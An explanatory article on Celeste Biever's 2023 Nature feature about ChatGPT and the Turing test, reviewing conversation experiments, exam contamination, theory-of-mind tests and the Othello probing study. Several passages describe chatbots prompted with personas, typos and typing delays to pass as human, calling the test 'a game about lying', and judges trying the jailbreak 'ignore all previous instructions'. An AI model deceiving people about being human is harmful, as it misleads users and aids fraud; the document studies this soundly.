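# Celeste Biever's Nature reporting on ChatGPT, the Turing test and how to evaluate AI

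## Celeste Biever and her 2023 feature on testing AI

Celeste Biever is a science journalist and editor at the journal Nature. In July 2023 Nature published her feature *ChatGPT broke the Turing test*, about how researchers should assess artificial intelligence (AI) now that chatbots can pass for people in short conversations. ChatGPT is a chatbot that the US company OpenAI released in November 2022. OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, in March 2023, and much of the debate in the feature is about what GPT-4 could and could not do.

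The feature is on pages 686 to 689 of Nature's volume 619, according to the reference list of *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025). In it, Biever reports on other people's experiments, and most of the opinions are also other people's.

### Career

In 2023, Biever was Nature's chief news and features editor, based in London, according to the note under her byline. She had earlier reported for New Scientist, a British weekly magazine. The blog post *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* records that she was one of the judges at a 2012 Turing test contest at Bletchley Park and wrote New Scientist's report on it.

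Biever was still sharing Nature's journalism on her Bluesky account, celestebiever.bsky.social (2025), in November 2025. Some of her posts were about AI, including one on a Google DeepMind program that learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft. She shares colleagues' stories as well as her own, so a post does not show that she wrote the article. The AI stories with her byline include the 2012 contest report and the 2023 feature.

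### Terms used in the feature

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given a stretch of text during training, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. To write an answer, the model produces one word or fragment, adds it to the text so far and predicts again. Chatbot companies usually train the model further on examples of good replies and on human ratings.

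A language model uses the same procedure to produce a joke, a legal argument and the solution to a puzzle. This is one source of the dispute that Biever reports. A correct answer might come from a general method the model has learned or from a close match to something in its training text, and the answer alone is often not enough to tell which.

The Turing test is named after the British mathematician Alan Turing, who described an "imitation game" in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time and tries to work out which is which. The machine does well if the judge cannot reliably tell. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) point out in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that Turing set no numerical pass mark. Researchers have since proposed several. In many later versions, the judge talks to only one hidden partner and then guesses whether it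 is a person or a machine. Whether a chatbot has "passed" therefore depends on the version and the pass mark.

*AI is closer than ever to passing the Turing test for intelligence*, published in The Conversation, sets out the reasoning behind the test. People are intelligent, so a machine that imitates them well is probably intelligent too. The weak point is that a machine might produce humanlike conversation without being intelligent. Passing the test also doesn't show that a machine is conscious or can feel pain. The test may still be useful to a reader who rejects the inference. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) treats it as a way to measure how closely AI writing resembles human writing, and as a starting point for studying deception by AI.

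A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A simple one might consist of a thousand multiple-choice questions, with the percentage of correct answers as the score. Because every system answers the same questions, researchers can compare systems or track progress from year to year. A high score does not by itself show ability beyond those questions. A benchmark labelled "reasoning" measures reasoning only if its questions are hard to answer without it.

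Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or close copies of them. For example, if a website publishes an old law exam with answers and a company trains a model on text from that site, the model may do well on the exam partly by reproducing what it has already processed. Researchers can search the training data for strings of words that match the questions, but this can miss paraphrases and translations. Outsiders usually cannot search at all, because companies seldom publish their training data.

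### The argument of the feature

Biever's argument moves from conversation to exams, and from there to tests that researchers designed to probe reasoning more directly.

Conversation comes first because the change was most visible there. In Human or Not, an online game based on the Turing test, players who were chatting with an AI recognised it only about 60% of the time. If a machine can do that well in a short chat, the chat is a poor test of its other abilities.

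Exams look like a more demanding measure, but they have two problems as a test of LLMs. OpenAI had reported high marks for GPT-4 on tests written for people, including a bar exam for lawyers, but contamination could have inflated those marks. Even uninflated marks would be hard to interpret, because an examiner who passes a law student assumes the student has abilities the exam doesn't test, such as following a client's story. Those assumptions come from long experience of people, and nobody had comparable experience of LLMs.

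The feature then covers two other kinds of evidence. One comes from tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or know. Psychologists test this with short stories about characters who hold false beliefs, a method that examines only a model's answers. The other is a board-game experiment in which researchers also examined the internal activity that led to a model's answers, looking for signs that it kept track of the state of play.

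The evidence on the other side comes from ConceptARC, a 2023 set of coloured-grid visual puzzles from the team of Melanie Mitchell, a professor of complexity at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico. Each puzzle requires abstract reasoning, which means finding a general rule in a few examples and applying it to a new case. People found most of the puzzles easy, but GPT-4 failed most of them.

So the same model could do well on a professional exam and badly on a puzzle that needs no professional knowledge. That combination would be surprising in a person, and Biever asks how to interpret it in a machine.

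### Two titles

Nature ran the article under two titles. Online it was "ChatGPT broke the Turing test — the race is on for new ways to assess ...", and in print it was "The easy intelligence tests that AI chatbots fail". The online title emphasizes what chatbots had achieved and the search for new tests, while the print title emphasizes the chatbots' shortcomings. Each title covers about half of the article's argument.

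"Broke" is also ambiguous. It can mean that ChatGPT passed the test, or that chatbots have made the test useless as a measure of intelligence. The second could be true without the first, if machines do well on common versions of the test through abilities that have little to do with reasoning, long before any machine meets its strictest standard.

Mitchell, one of the feature's main sources, rejects the claim that LLMs have passed the Turing test. She told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that people have taken the test "too literally" and that those who say LLMs have passed it are using the term glibly. In her view, Turing offered the game as a way to help people imagine an intelligent machine, not as a precisely specified test.

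### Two camps, and the case for many tests

The feature's one-line summary is that LLMs "mimic human chatter, but scientists disagree on their ability to reason". Tomer Ullman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard University, described two camps to Biever. Researchers in one think the models' successes reflect some degree of reasoning or understanding, while those in the other are more cautious about drawing that conclusion.

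Ullman said the researchers were split because neither camp had conclusive evidence. If a high score is compatible with both reasoning and sophisticated matching, two competent researchers can accept the score and still disagree. More scores of the same kind will not resolve the disagreement. A test would help if the two explanations predicted different results on it, for example if the familiar answer were wrong and only someone who worked through the new case would get it right.

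Mitchell wanted better tests for a practical reason, which was that anyone who intends to rely on an LLM needs to know where it fails, regardless of whether it understands. A hospital can decide whether a system is safe for a given task without a theory of intelligence, but it needs evidence about that task, including the unusual cases.

Michael Frank, a psychologist at Stanford University, argued for many tests instead of a single successor to the Turing test. His view is persuasive largely because the results are uneven. A single verdict of "intelligent" or "not intelligent" would hide the difference between GPT-4's exam marks and its puzzle scores, which is what researchers are trying to explain. But with many tests there is no obvious endpoint, and people can still disagree about which results matter most.

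| Person | Affiliation in 2023 | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Tomer Ullman | Harvard University | Researchers fall into two camps because the evidence for either view is inconclusive |
| Melanie Mitchell | Santa Fe Institute | Testing has a practical purpose: users need to know the systems' limits |
| Michael Frank | Stanford University | The field needs many tests, not one replacement for the Turing test |

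Other people quoted in the feature worked for AI companies. A company that sells an AI system has an interest in how the public interprets the system's scores. Its employees' remarks may still be right, and company researchers may know details of a model's training that outsiders cannot check.

### What Biever asserts and what she attributes

Biever describes the problem: chatbots have become convincing in conversation, familiar tests are no longer very informative, and scientists disagree about what explains the chatbots' performance. The interpretations come from the people she interviewed, and the experimental results come from the teams whose work she reports. Ullman describes the field as divided into two camps, and Frank calls for many tests.

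*The next question after Turing's question* (2025) states that Nature "announced" in July 2023 that ChatGPT had passed the Turing test. This appears to refer to Biever's feature, since the journal and month match and the wording is close to one reading of the feature's online title. But a news feature is not a finding by the journal that publishes it, and this one reported a disagreement.

Rahimov and colleagues read the feature as arguing that the Turing test is no longer relevant and that researchers should focus only on other benchmarks, such as ConceptARC. The word "only" is hard to reconcile with Frank's call for a wide range of tests. They also say their own simple version of the Turing test is based on an experiment "conducted by" Biever, but elsewhere in the paper they attribute the design to the team behind Human or Not.

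Their main objection is that the weakness lies in short, undemanding versions of the test, and that researchers should improve the test instead of discarding it. They would have judges compare a person and a machine side by side, talk to them for longer and earn a bonus for identifying them correctly. This is compatible with Frank's position, because a harder conversation test could be one of many tests. It would still measure whether judges can tell a machine from a person, and the two camps could continue to disagree about whether a machine that passed had done so by reasoning.

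## Conversation tests: can people tell a chatbot from a person?

### Turing's game and his prediction

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, first described the game without a machine. A man and a woman sit out of a judge's sight and answer typed questions. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the judge. Turing then asked whether the judge would "decide wrongly as often" if a machine took the man's part. The pass mark in this version is the man's success rate. If judges take the man for the woman in 40% of games, a machine that fools them in about 40% of its games has done as well as the man.

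Later in the paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play well enough that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of a correct identification after five minutes of questioning. People have often treated this figure as the pass mark, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that it belongs to a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000. A machine could fulfil that prediction by fooling judges in 30% of games, and the judges would still be right more than twice as often as they were wrong.

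In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine passed, according to *A Rigorous Turing Test*. This is compatible with his earlier forecast if that one was about partial success. In the same broadcast, he suggested the version in which a jury questions a single hidden partner.

### Contests with earlier chatbots

Biever had been a judge in a Turing test. On 23 June 2012, in the centenary year of Turing's birth, 30 judges at Bletchley Park chatted with 25 hidden people and five programs (Owano, 2012, *Chatbot Eugene put to Turing test wins first prize*). They held 150 conversations, according to The Aperiodical, a mathematics blog. The winning program, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old boy and convinced 29.17% of the judges, by the organisers' count in *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* The organisers used two formats, one with a single hidden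 partner and one with a person and a program side by side, and found the second harder for the programs.

The winning score was just short of the 30% in Turing's prediction. In June 2014 the organisers held a second contest, at the Royal Society in London, and Eugene Goostman convinced a third of the 30 judges. The University of Reading called this a "historic milestone", and one of its professors, Kevin Warwick, declared that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time. *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), a post on a Harvard University blog, rejected the claim. The organisers had treated Turing's prediction as his criterion, as *A Rigorous Turing Test* explains. The chatbot's persona as a Ukrainian boy may also have helped, because it gave judges a reason to excuse his English and his ignorance.

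The Loebner Prize was a similar contest, held regularly from 1991 to 2019 and funded by the businessman and philanthropist Hugh Loebner. The best program each year won a bronze medal and several thousand dollars. A program that fooled half the judges in a side-by-side test would have won a silver medal and $25,000. The gold medal, worth $100,000, also required a robot body. Nobody won silver or gold, although the organisers tried game lengths from 5 to 25 minutes.

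Rob Wortham, a computer scientist, co-directed the British AI society that hosted the contest from 2014. He told Biever that the contest ended because Loebner had died and the money had run out. He thought LLMs would have had a good chance of fooling the judges, and that it was a coincidence that the contest ended shortly before they became prominent. The contest therefore ran for nearly thirty years without testing the systems people now argue about.

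### Human or Not

AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that develops LLMs, released the game Human or Not in 2023, and more than 1.5 million people played it in the first month. The company's paper, *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023), describes the rules. Each player chatted for two minutes with another player or a bot. They took turns, with 20 seconds to write a message of up to 100 characters, and usually sent four or five messages each. The player then guessed whether the partner was a person or a bot.

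The developers gave each bot a character, usually with a name, age, job and home town. One was a sassy 42-year-old production worker from Rio de Janeiro who made spelling mistakes and was bad at maths. The developers also gave the bots local news and weather, delayed their replies to imitate typing, and had some bots leave the chat if the player offended them. The bots ran on several LLMs, including GPT-4 and AI21's own Jurassic-2.

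Players guessed correctly in 68% of all games. They were right in 73% of games with a person and 60% of games with a bot.

Many of the players' methods for spotting bots did not work well. In chats that included a comment about spelling, players identified bots only 54.7% of the time, perhaps because they took spelling mistakes as a sign of a person. They did better when they asked for something that chatbots usually refuse to do, identifying bots 64.9% of the time. Players also associated rudeness with people. They recognised rude human partners as human 86.7% of the time, but identified vulgar bots only 52.1% of the time.

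Some players pretended to be bots, for example by starting messages with "As an AI language model". This makes the results harder to interpret, since a player who received a nonsensical reply could reasonably suspect that it came from a person who was joking.

The 60% figure means that players mistook the bot for a person in 40% of games against bots. That exceeds the 30% in Turing's prediction, though the games lasted two minutes instead of five and players had no person alongside for comparison. The bots were still some way from being indistinguishable from people. Players called real people human 73% of the time and bots human 40% of the time, whereas the two rates would be equal if players could not tell the difference. Jannai and colleagues compare the 60% with the 50% that guessing would give and describe it as not much higher than chance. The 33-point gap between people and bots is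 a better guide, because it allows for how often players called anyone human.

Human or Not does not support the feature's online title if "broke" means "passed". The feature's text is more careful than its title. Biever reports that researchers think LLMs would probably pass the "popular conception" of the test, by fooling many people for a short time.

### Expert judges, deceit and anthropomorphism

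François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google and the creator of a puzzle test that the feature also covers, thought an expert could still tell an LLM from a person, and told Biever that he definitely could. His method is to change a scenario that appears often in training text, because the model may still give the answer to the familiar version. For example, a judge could pose the old riddle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, but say that the boat holds all three at once instead of only one. A model that still lists the usual series of crossings has probably matched the riddle to its training text.

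Human or Not could not test this claim, because its players were members of the public and 100 characters is too few to set out a scenario like the one with the boat.

Chollet also objected that the test rewards deceit. It gives developers a reason to work on typing delays and deliberate spelling mistakes, both of which AI21's developers used, even though these don't make a system more useful.

Wortham was more concerned about the judges, and warned Biever of a "curse of anthropomorphization". He said people can only make sense of goal-directed behaviour by using a human model, so they imagine that a machine thinks as they do. The usual example is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot to which people have attributed human qualities even though it follows simple written rules. If judges do the same, a high score may reflect this tendency more than the machine's abilities.

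### The Jones and Bergen studies

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, have since run several tests that include ELIZA for comparison. Their 2023 paper, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, cites Biever's feature as an example of public speculation that GPT-4 would pass. It also criticises Human or Not for its short chats and for making players try to prove they were human while questioning their partner. In Jones and Bergen's version, one side asked the questions and the other answered, for up to five minutes.

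They analysed 4,730 games. Judges decided that real people were human 66% of the time. They decided the same of GPT-4 49.7% of the time with the best prompt (its instructions) and 6% with the worst. With a prompt from Human or Not, GPT-4 scored 21%, about half the rate that bots achieved in that game. ELIZA scored 22%.

Their next study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), had 500 paid participants, who each played one round. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA. The title's claim depends on comparing 54% with the 50% expected from guessing, but GPT-4 still scored lower than real people.

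A judge who chats with only one hidden partner has to compare that partner with a general idea of how people write. Jones and Bergen therefore moved to a three-party test, closer to Turing's, in which the judge chats with a person and an AI system on a split screen and decides which one is the person. They released the first results in 2025 and published the journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, in 2026. In the five-minute games, 126 students and 158 paid online participants took turns as judges and as hidden people. Some models received a "persona" prompt, which told them to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

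The journal version adds a set of 15-minute games that used GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. The table shows how often judges picked the AI system as the human, where random guessing would give 50%.

| AI system | Students, 5 minutes | Online participants, 5 minutes | Online participants, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
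| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both groups, judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of games with the persona and 36% without it. Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a prompt does not undermine the result, because every program needs instructions of some kind. They accept that the models could not easily work out on their own what would make them seem human.

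A score of 73% is in some ways odder than 50%. Judges who cannot tell two partners apart should pick each about half the time, so these judges had noticed a difference and misread it. Rahimov and colleagues, discussing an earlier study in the series, treat any machine score above 50% as a sign that the experiment went wrong. Jones and Bergen reply that real people also vary in how human they seem, and that a model can fit a judge's idea of a person better than the person does. This explanation is plausible, and it means that the test depends partly on what judges expect of people and chatbots, which can change.

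The ELIZA results only partly support Wortham's warning. Judges picked a rule-following program from the 1960s over a real person in 23% of games, which suggests that some were gullible or inattentive. But others reasoned wrongly from their ideas about modern chatbots, explaining that ELIZA had seemed too sarcastic or rude to be an AI.

Some evidence also supports Chollet. Judges were most accurate when they typed something strange or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the partner to ignore all previous instructions. Most made small talk instead, and the few who tried these tactics may have been better judges anyway. Judges who knew more about LLMs were slightly more accurate in the 2023 study but not in the three-party games. None of the studies recruited specialists, so nobody has properly tested Chollet's claim about himself.

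### Stricter tests and later results

*A Rigorous Turing Test* reports an experiment at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand in which GPT-4-Turbo, an earlier model than GPT-4.5, did much worse. The researchers ran the three-player game in person with no time limit, and 36 of 37 judges identified the machine. They also ran Turing's original game with a man and a woman, which the other experiments had left out, and judges were right in only 16 of 37 games, close to chance.

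The researchers suggest that time limits may explain why other teams reported a pass. Their own data offer little support for this, because judges were not significantly more accurate in longer games, and the models in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games still passed. The prompt is at least as likely a reason. GPT-4-Turbo had to answer in formal language and in no more than two sentences, whereas the successful persona used slang. Jones and Bergen's results without a persona were also poor. The Canterbury result is good evidence about one model with one prompt, but it does not show that GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 would fail under the same conditions.

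Rahimov and colleagues tested the same model, a very small LLM called Llama 3.2 1B that was prompted to act human, in two ways. In a two-minute chat with one partner, 44% of judges identified it. In a five-minute side-by-side test with a bonus for the right answer, 71% did. The groups were small (41 and 31 judges), and because several conditions changed at once, the experiment does not show which change helped.

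*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finland, where the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. Judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three, so the model met the pass mark the researchers had set in advance. But with so few games, the test could easily have missed a modest ability to spot the model.

Passing as a person was harder in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of spoken dialogue systems, human judges correctly classified 84% of the dialogues between a person and a machine. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes group chats among 17 people and 19 LLMs in which every participant judged the others, and participants still sometimes mistook models for people.

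### Is the test worth keeping?

Chollet told Biever that Turing's game was "more like a thought experiment" than a test to run on a machine, which is close to Mitchell's view. On that reading, neither 73% nor 36 out of 37 shows whether a machine thinks. The Canterbury researchers argue that nobody can fairly dismiss the test until someone has run it as Turing described. Turing's paper gives some support to both views. He specified typed answers and separate rooms, as one would for a real experiment, but not how many games to play or how long they should last.

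Scholars were arguing about the test long before LLMs, and Jones and Bergen summarise the main objections in their 2023 paper. Some critics think it is too easy, because people are quick to see a mind in a simple program. Others think it is too hard, because the machine has to lie while the person can be honest. Still others argue that no test of behaviour is enough, because intelligence depends on what happens inside the system. Longer games and better judges would help with the first objection but not the last.

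Jones and Bergen defend the test on narrower grounds. A benchmark has fixed questions, which can end up in training data, while a judge can change the subject or follow up on a weak answer. They also value the test as a direct measure of deception. "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models," Jones said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, adding that the models seem to be very good at it. Chollet thinks computer science shouldn't make the test a goal because it involves deceit, but people trying to protect the public from fraud by chatbots have a reason to keep running it.

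## Exams, theory-of-mind tests and a board game as evidence of reasoning

### GPT-4's exam results and the contamination check

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published the model's scores on about 30 exams written for people. They included the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use in licensing lawyers, the GRE, which US graduate schools use in admissions, and Advanced Placement (AP) exams for high-school students. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists a bar exam score of 298 out of 400, in the top 10% of test takers. GPT-3.5, the older model behind ChatGPT, scored 213, in the bottom 10%.

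GPT-4 did much worse on other tests. It reached only the 54th percentile on the writing part of the GRE, compared with the 99th on the verbal part. It scored 2 out of 5 on both AP English exams and solved 3 of 45 hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. Anyone who attributes its bar exam score to a general ability to reason also has to explain these low scores.

The exams came mostly from published past papers and practice books, so GPT-4 could have trained on some of the questions. To check, OpenAI removed the spaces and symbols from the questions and the training text. It then picked three random 50-character strings from each question and flagged the question if any of them appeared in the training text. It recalculated the score without the flagged questions and reported the lower of the two scores. OpenAI did not retrain the model without those questions.

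The contamination check flagged 39% of the questions on the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and GPT-4's score rose from 163 to 169 without them. It also flagged 82% of the multiple-choice questions on AP English Literature, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 73% to 60% when they were excluded. Most of the changes were small, and they went in both directions, so OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect overall.

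Some researchers doubted the check was strict enough. The blog post *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* calls it brittle, because it would miss a question whose names and numbers had changed. OpenAI acknowledged this kind of weakness and said it had not checked the smaller data set used for training on human feedback.

The post also gives more direct evidence of memorisation, using problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. Horace He, a programmer, found that the model solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. The bloggers then tried problems from different times in 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy ones published before 5 September but none published after 12 September. Problems are unlikely to have become that much harder within a week, so memorisation is the best explanation.

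This does not discredit every exam score. OpenAI used recent problems for its own Codeforces result, which was below the 5th percentile. The check found no bar exam questions in the training data, and the post infers that OpenAI's collaborators had prepared a fresh exam. Contamination is therefore a fairly weak objection to GPT-4's bar exam score, its best-known result.

### Reworded questions and what a score means

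Another way to look for memorisation is to reword a question without changing the problem. Christian Terwiesch, a professor at the Wharton business school, had given ChatGPT his operations management exam. He graded its answer about a bottleneck at an iron ore factory A+, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Mitchell took an exam question that ChatGPT had answered well and rewrote it with a different story. By her account in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 088*, ChatGPT did badly on the new version. She doubted that a system understood the underlying concepts if changing the story made it fail.

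Mitchell's example was a single question that she tried on ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3.5. A reader commented under *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* that GPT-4 answered the same prompt correctly every time. That test was brief and informal, but a later model, GPT-4o, also did as well on rewritten medical licensing questions as on the originals. Mitchell had found a real weakness in the ChatGPT of early 2023, but later models seem to have less of it, at least on exams.

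Brenden Lake, a cognitive scientist at New York University, told Biever that LLMs learn only from language, without experience of the objects and feelings that words refer to. In his view, they show that "you can have very fluent language without genuine understanding". Better scores would not remove this doubt, even for a model that had never trained on exam questions.

Sam Bowman, a language-technology scientist at the same university, warned against dismissing GPT-4's scores as memorisation. He also worked for Anthropic, a company that develops its own LLMs. Contamination "complicates the claims a little bit", he said, but he didn't think it changed the big picture much. GPT-4's bar exam results fit his view better than its results on the Codeforces problems do.

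Nick Ryder, a researcher at OpenAI, told Biever that nobody should derive "any amount of equivalence" between a person and an LLM from their results on the same test. He said the scores showed how the model performed on that task and were not a claim about humanlike reasoning. But the abstract of OpenAI's report describes GPT-4's performance on various exams as "human-level". A percentile also compares the model with people, and it depends on who is in the comparison group.

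In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) tried to trace the source of GPT-4's bar exam percentile. The exam has no official percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. The closest match he found was a chart for the February sitting of the Illinois bar exam. Most people who sit the exam in February failed it in July, and they score lower than first-time candidates. Martínez therefore looked up GPT-4's score in a July chart. He also estimated how it compared with first-time candidates nationally, assuming their scores followed a bell curve.

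| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July test takers | 68th percentile | 86th percentile | 48th percentile |
| First-time test takers | 62nd percentile | 79th percentile | 42nd percentile |
| People who passed | 45th percentile | 69th percentile | 15th percentile |

(Martínez's abstract gives 48th instead of 45th for the whole exam among people who passed.)

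The researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* But Martínez seems right that a group made up largely of people who have failed before is a poor standard for a claim about lawyers. He took GPT-4's score as given when calculating his percentiles. He reproduced the multiple-choice half of the score but questioned how the original team graded the essays. If the score is right, GPT-4 still did better than most candidates, though its essays were weak compared with those of people who passed.

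### "Sparks" and theory of mind

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research released a preprint called "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence usually means a system that can handle about as wide a range of intellectual tasks as a person can. After experimenting with an early version of GPT-4, the team wrote that the model could reasonably be considered an early, incomplete form of such a system. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, which developed GPT-4.

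Bubeck's team based part of their case on theory of mind. They gave GPT-4 tests inspired by those psychologists use with children, such as the Sally-Anne test. In the usual story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally still believes the marble is in the basket will say she'll look there. The team concluded that GPT-4 had "a very advanced theory of mind".

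Mitchell told Biever that the paper did not probe GPT-4 systematically and was "more like anthropology". Ullman said that matching human answers would not convince him without evidence of an underlying process that corresponded to human theory of mind. Bubeck agreed that GPT-4 "certainly does not think like a person", so he and the critics disagreed partly about whether that matters.

Ullman had already run his own tests in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), starting from stories that the psychologist Michal Kosinski had used to argue that LLMs have theory of mind. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe it holds chocolate, and GPT-3.5 gave that answer.

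Ullman then changed details that should change the answer. When the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that Sam believed it was full of chocolate. When Sam couldn't read, the figure was 98%. It was 87% even when Sam had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is away. The model gave a 99% probability that Mark thinks the cat is in the basket, although Mark had just taken it out.

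The model did not fail completely. When the bag was transparent, it was more likely to choose "popcorn" to complete a sentence about what Sam was delighted to have found. Ullman tested GPT-3.5, not GPT-4, so his results do not refute the Microsoft paper.

He argued that a few failures can matter more than many successes. Suppose a machine correctly answers a hundred small multiplications, such as 5 × 5, and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Scoring it 99% for multiplication would be a mistake, because the failure suggests that it never learned a general method. This is a good argument, provided that the altered question tests the same ability as the original.

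In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed Ullman's transparent-bag story a little at a time to find out where models go wrong. They found that the models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), spelling out such facts removes many of the errors on Ullman's stories. This suggests that the models lack some common sense but could still work out what a person believes if told what the person can see.

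GPT-4 has done better in larger studies than Ullman's examples might suggest. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared LLMs with 1,907 people on a wide set of tests. GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but struggled to recognise a faux pas, in which a speaker offends someone without realising it. Follow-up tests suggested that GPT-4 could make the necessary inference but tended not to commit to a conclusion. LLaMA2, a model from Meta, outperformed people on the faux pas test, apparently because of a bias towards assuming that speakers were ignorant.

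Newer "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, also do better on altered stories. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), these models got the answer completely wrong on only two kinds of change, labelled 2A and 2B. In Ullman's paper, 2A is the story with see-through containers, and 2B is the one where the cat sits on the containers instead of in them. In a similar story about a flower, Anthropic's model Claude first called the problem "a classic false belief task" and then treated it as one. The researchers attribute the mistake to the need to visualise the scene. Claude's words fit Ullman's explanation at least as well, since the story resembled a familiar one and the model gave the familiar answer.

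*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can predict what another person thinks and still fail to act in line with that prediction.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the dispute to two meanings of "having" theory of mind. One is giving the answers people give, and the other is reaching them by the same kind of computation. They compare this with the mirror test, in which an animal or child shows that it recognises its reflection by touching a red dot on its own forehead. A robot programmed to raise an arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot would also pass, but this would teach us nothing about self-recognition. Most of the evidence for theory of mind in LLMs concerns their answers, while most of the evidence against it concerns how they reach them, so both sets of results can be correct.

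Researchers have since begun to look for the process that Ullman asked about. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text, mainly in the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. One group of heads tracked whether a representation, such as Sally's belief, differed from the current state of the world. Another group, in later layers, retrieved the answer. The mechanism appears to be general, since an out-of-date photograph differs from the world in the same way an out-of-date belief does. The model therefore does more than recall familiar stories, though the study does not establish whether it also has a process specific to beliefs. It is also unclear whether people solve the task in the same way, because psychologists disagree about how people do it.

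### The Othello experiment

It is hard to know what happens inside a large chatbot, or what was in its training data. Kenneth Li, a computer scientist at Harvard University, and his colleagues avoided both problems by training their own small model on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

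In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the model only to predict the next move, from lists of moves such as "D6" alone. They gave it no board or rules, and it started with no information about which squares were next to each other. One version trained on about 110,000 championship games, and another on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves.

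After training on the random games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained model. To test whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy, excluding every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. That copy made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on a test that included openings absent from its training data.

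They then tested whether the model represented the board internally. As the model processes a game, it produces numbers called activations. The researchers trained a probe, a small separate program, to predict from these numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares. A similar probe on an untrained model was wrong on about 26%, so the information came mainly from what the model had learned.

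A probe can find information that a model never uses, so the last step was to test the effect of changing the activations. The researchers chose a disc, for example a white one on E6, and adjusted the activations until the probe classified it as black. Each adjustment was x′ = x − α(∂L/∂x), where x is the activations, L measures how far the probe's output is from the desired board, and α is the step size. They repeated the change in later layers, because the original disc could otherwise reappear there, and then let the model finish its calculation.

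The model's predictions changed to suit the altered board, which showed that it had used its record of the board to choose moves. The researchers counted the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included across 1,000 test positions. It averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they scored the original predictions against the altered board. The method worked just as well on positions that could never occur in a real game, where the average was 0.06.

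Bowman told Biever that this experiment and others, taken together, suggested that LLMs have at least a rudimentary ability to reason about abstract concepts. The Othello result supports his view because a model trained to predict the next item in a list had built and used a representation of the board, which it was never shown. He called LLMs' reasoning "spotty" and more limited than people's, but thought it improved as models got larger.

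The Othello experiment's relevance to chatbots is less clear. The board has 64 squares and the rules are fixed, and the model processed millions of games and nothing else. Li and colleagues did not test whether models trained on ordinary language do something similar, leaving that to future work. Keeping track of a board is also a fairly modest kind of reasoning. The errors on Ullman's transparent-bag test suggest that a chatbot's picture of everyday life can have gaps that the Othello model's picture of the board did not have.

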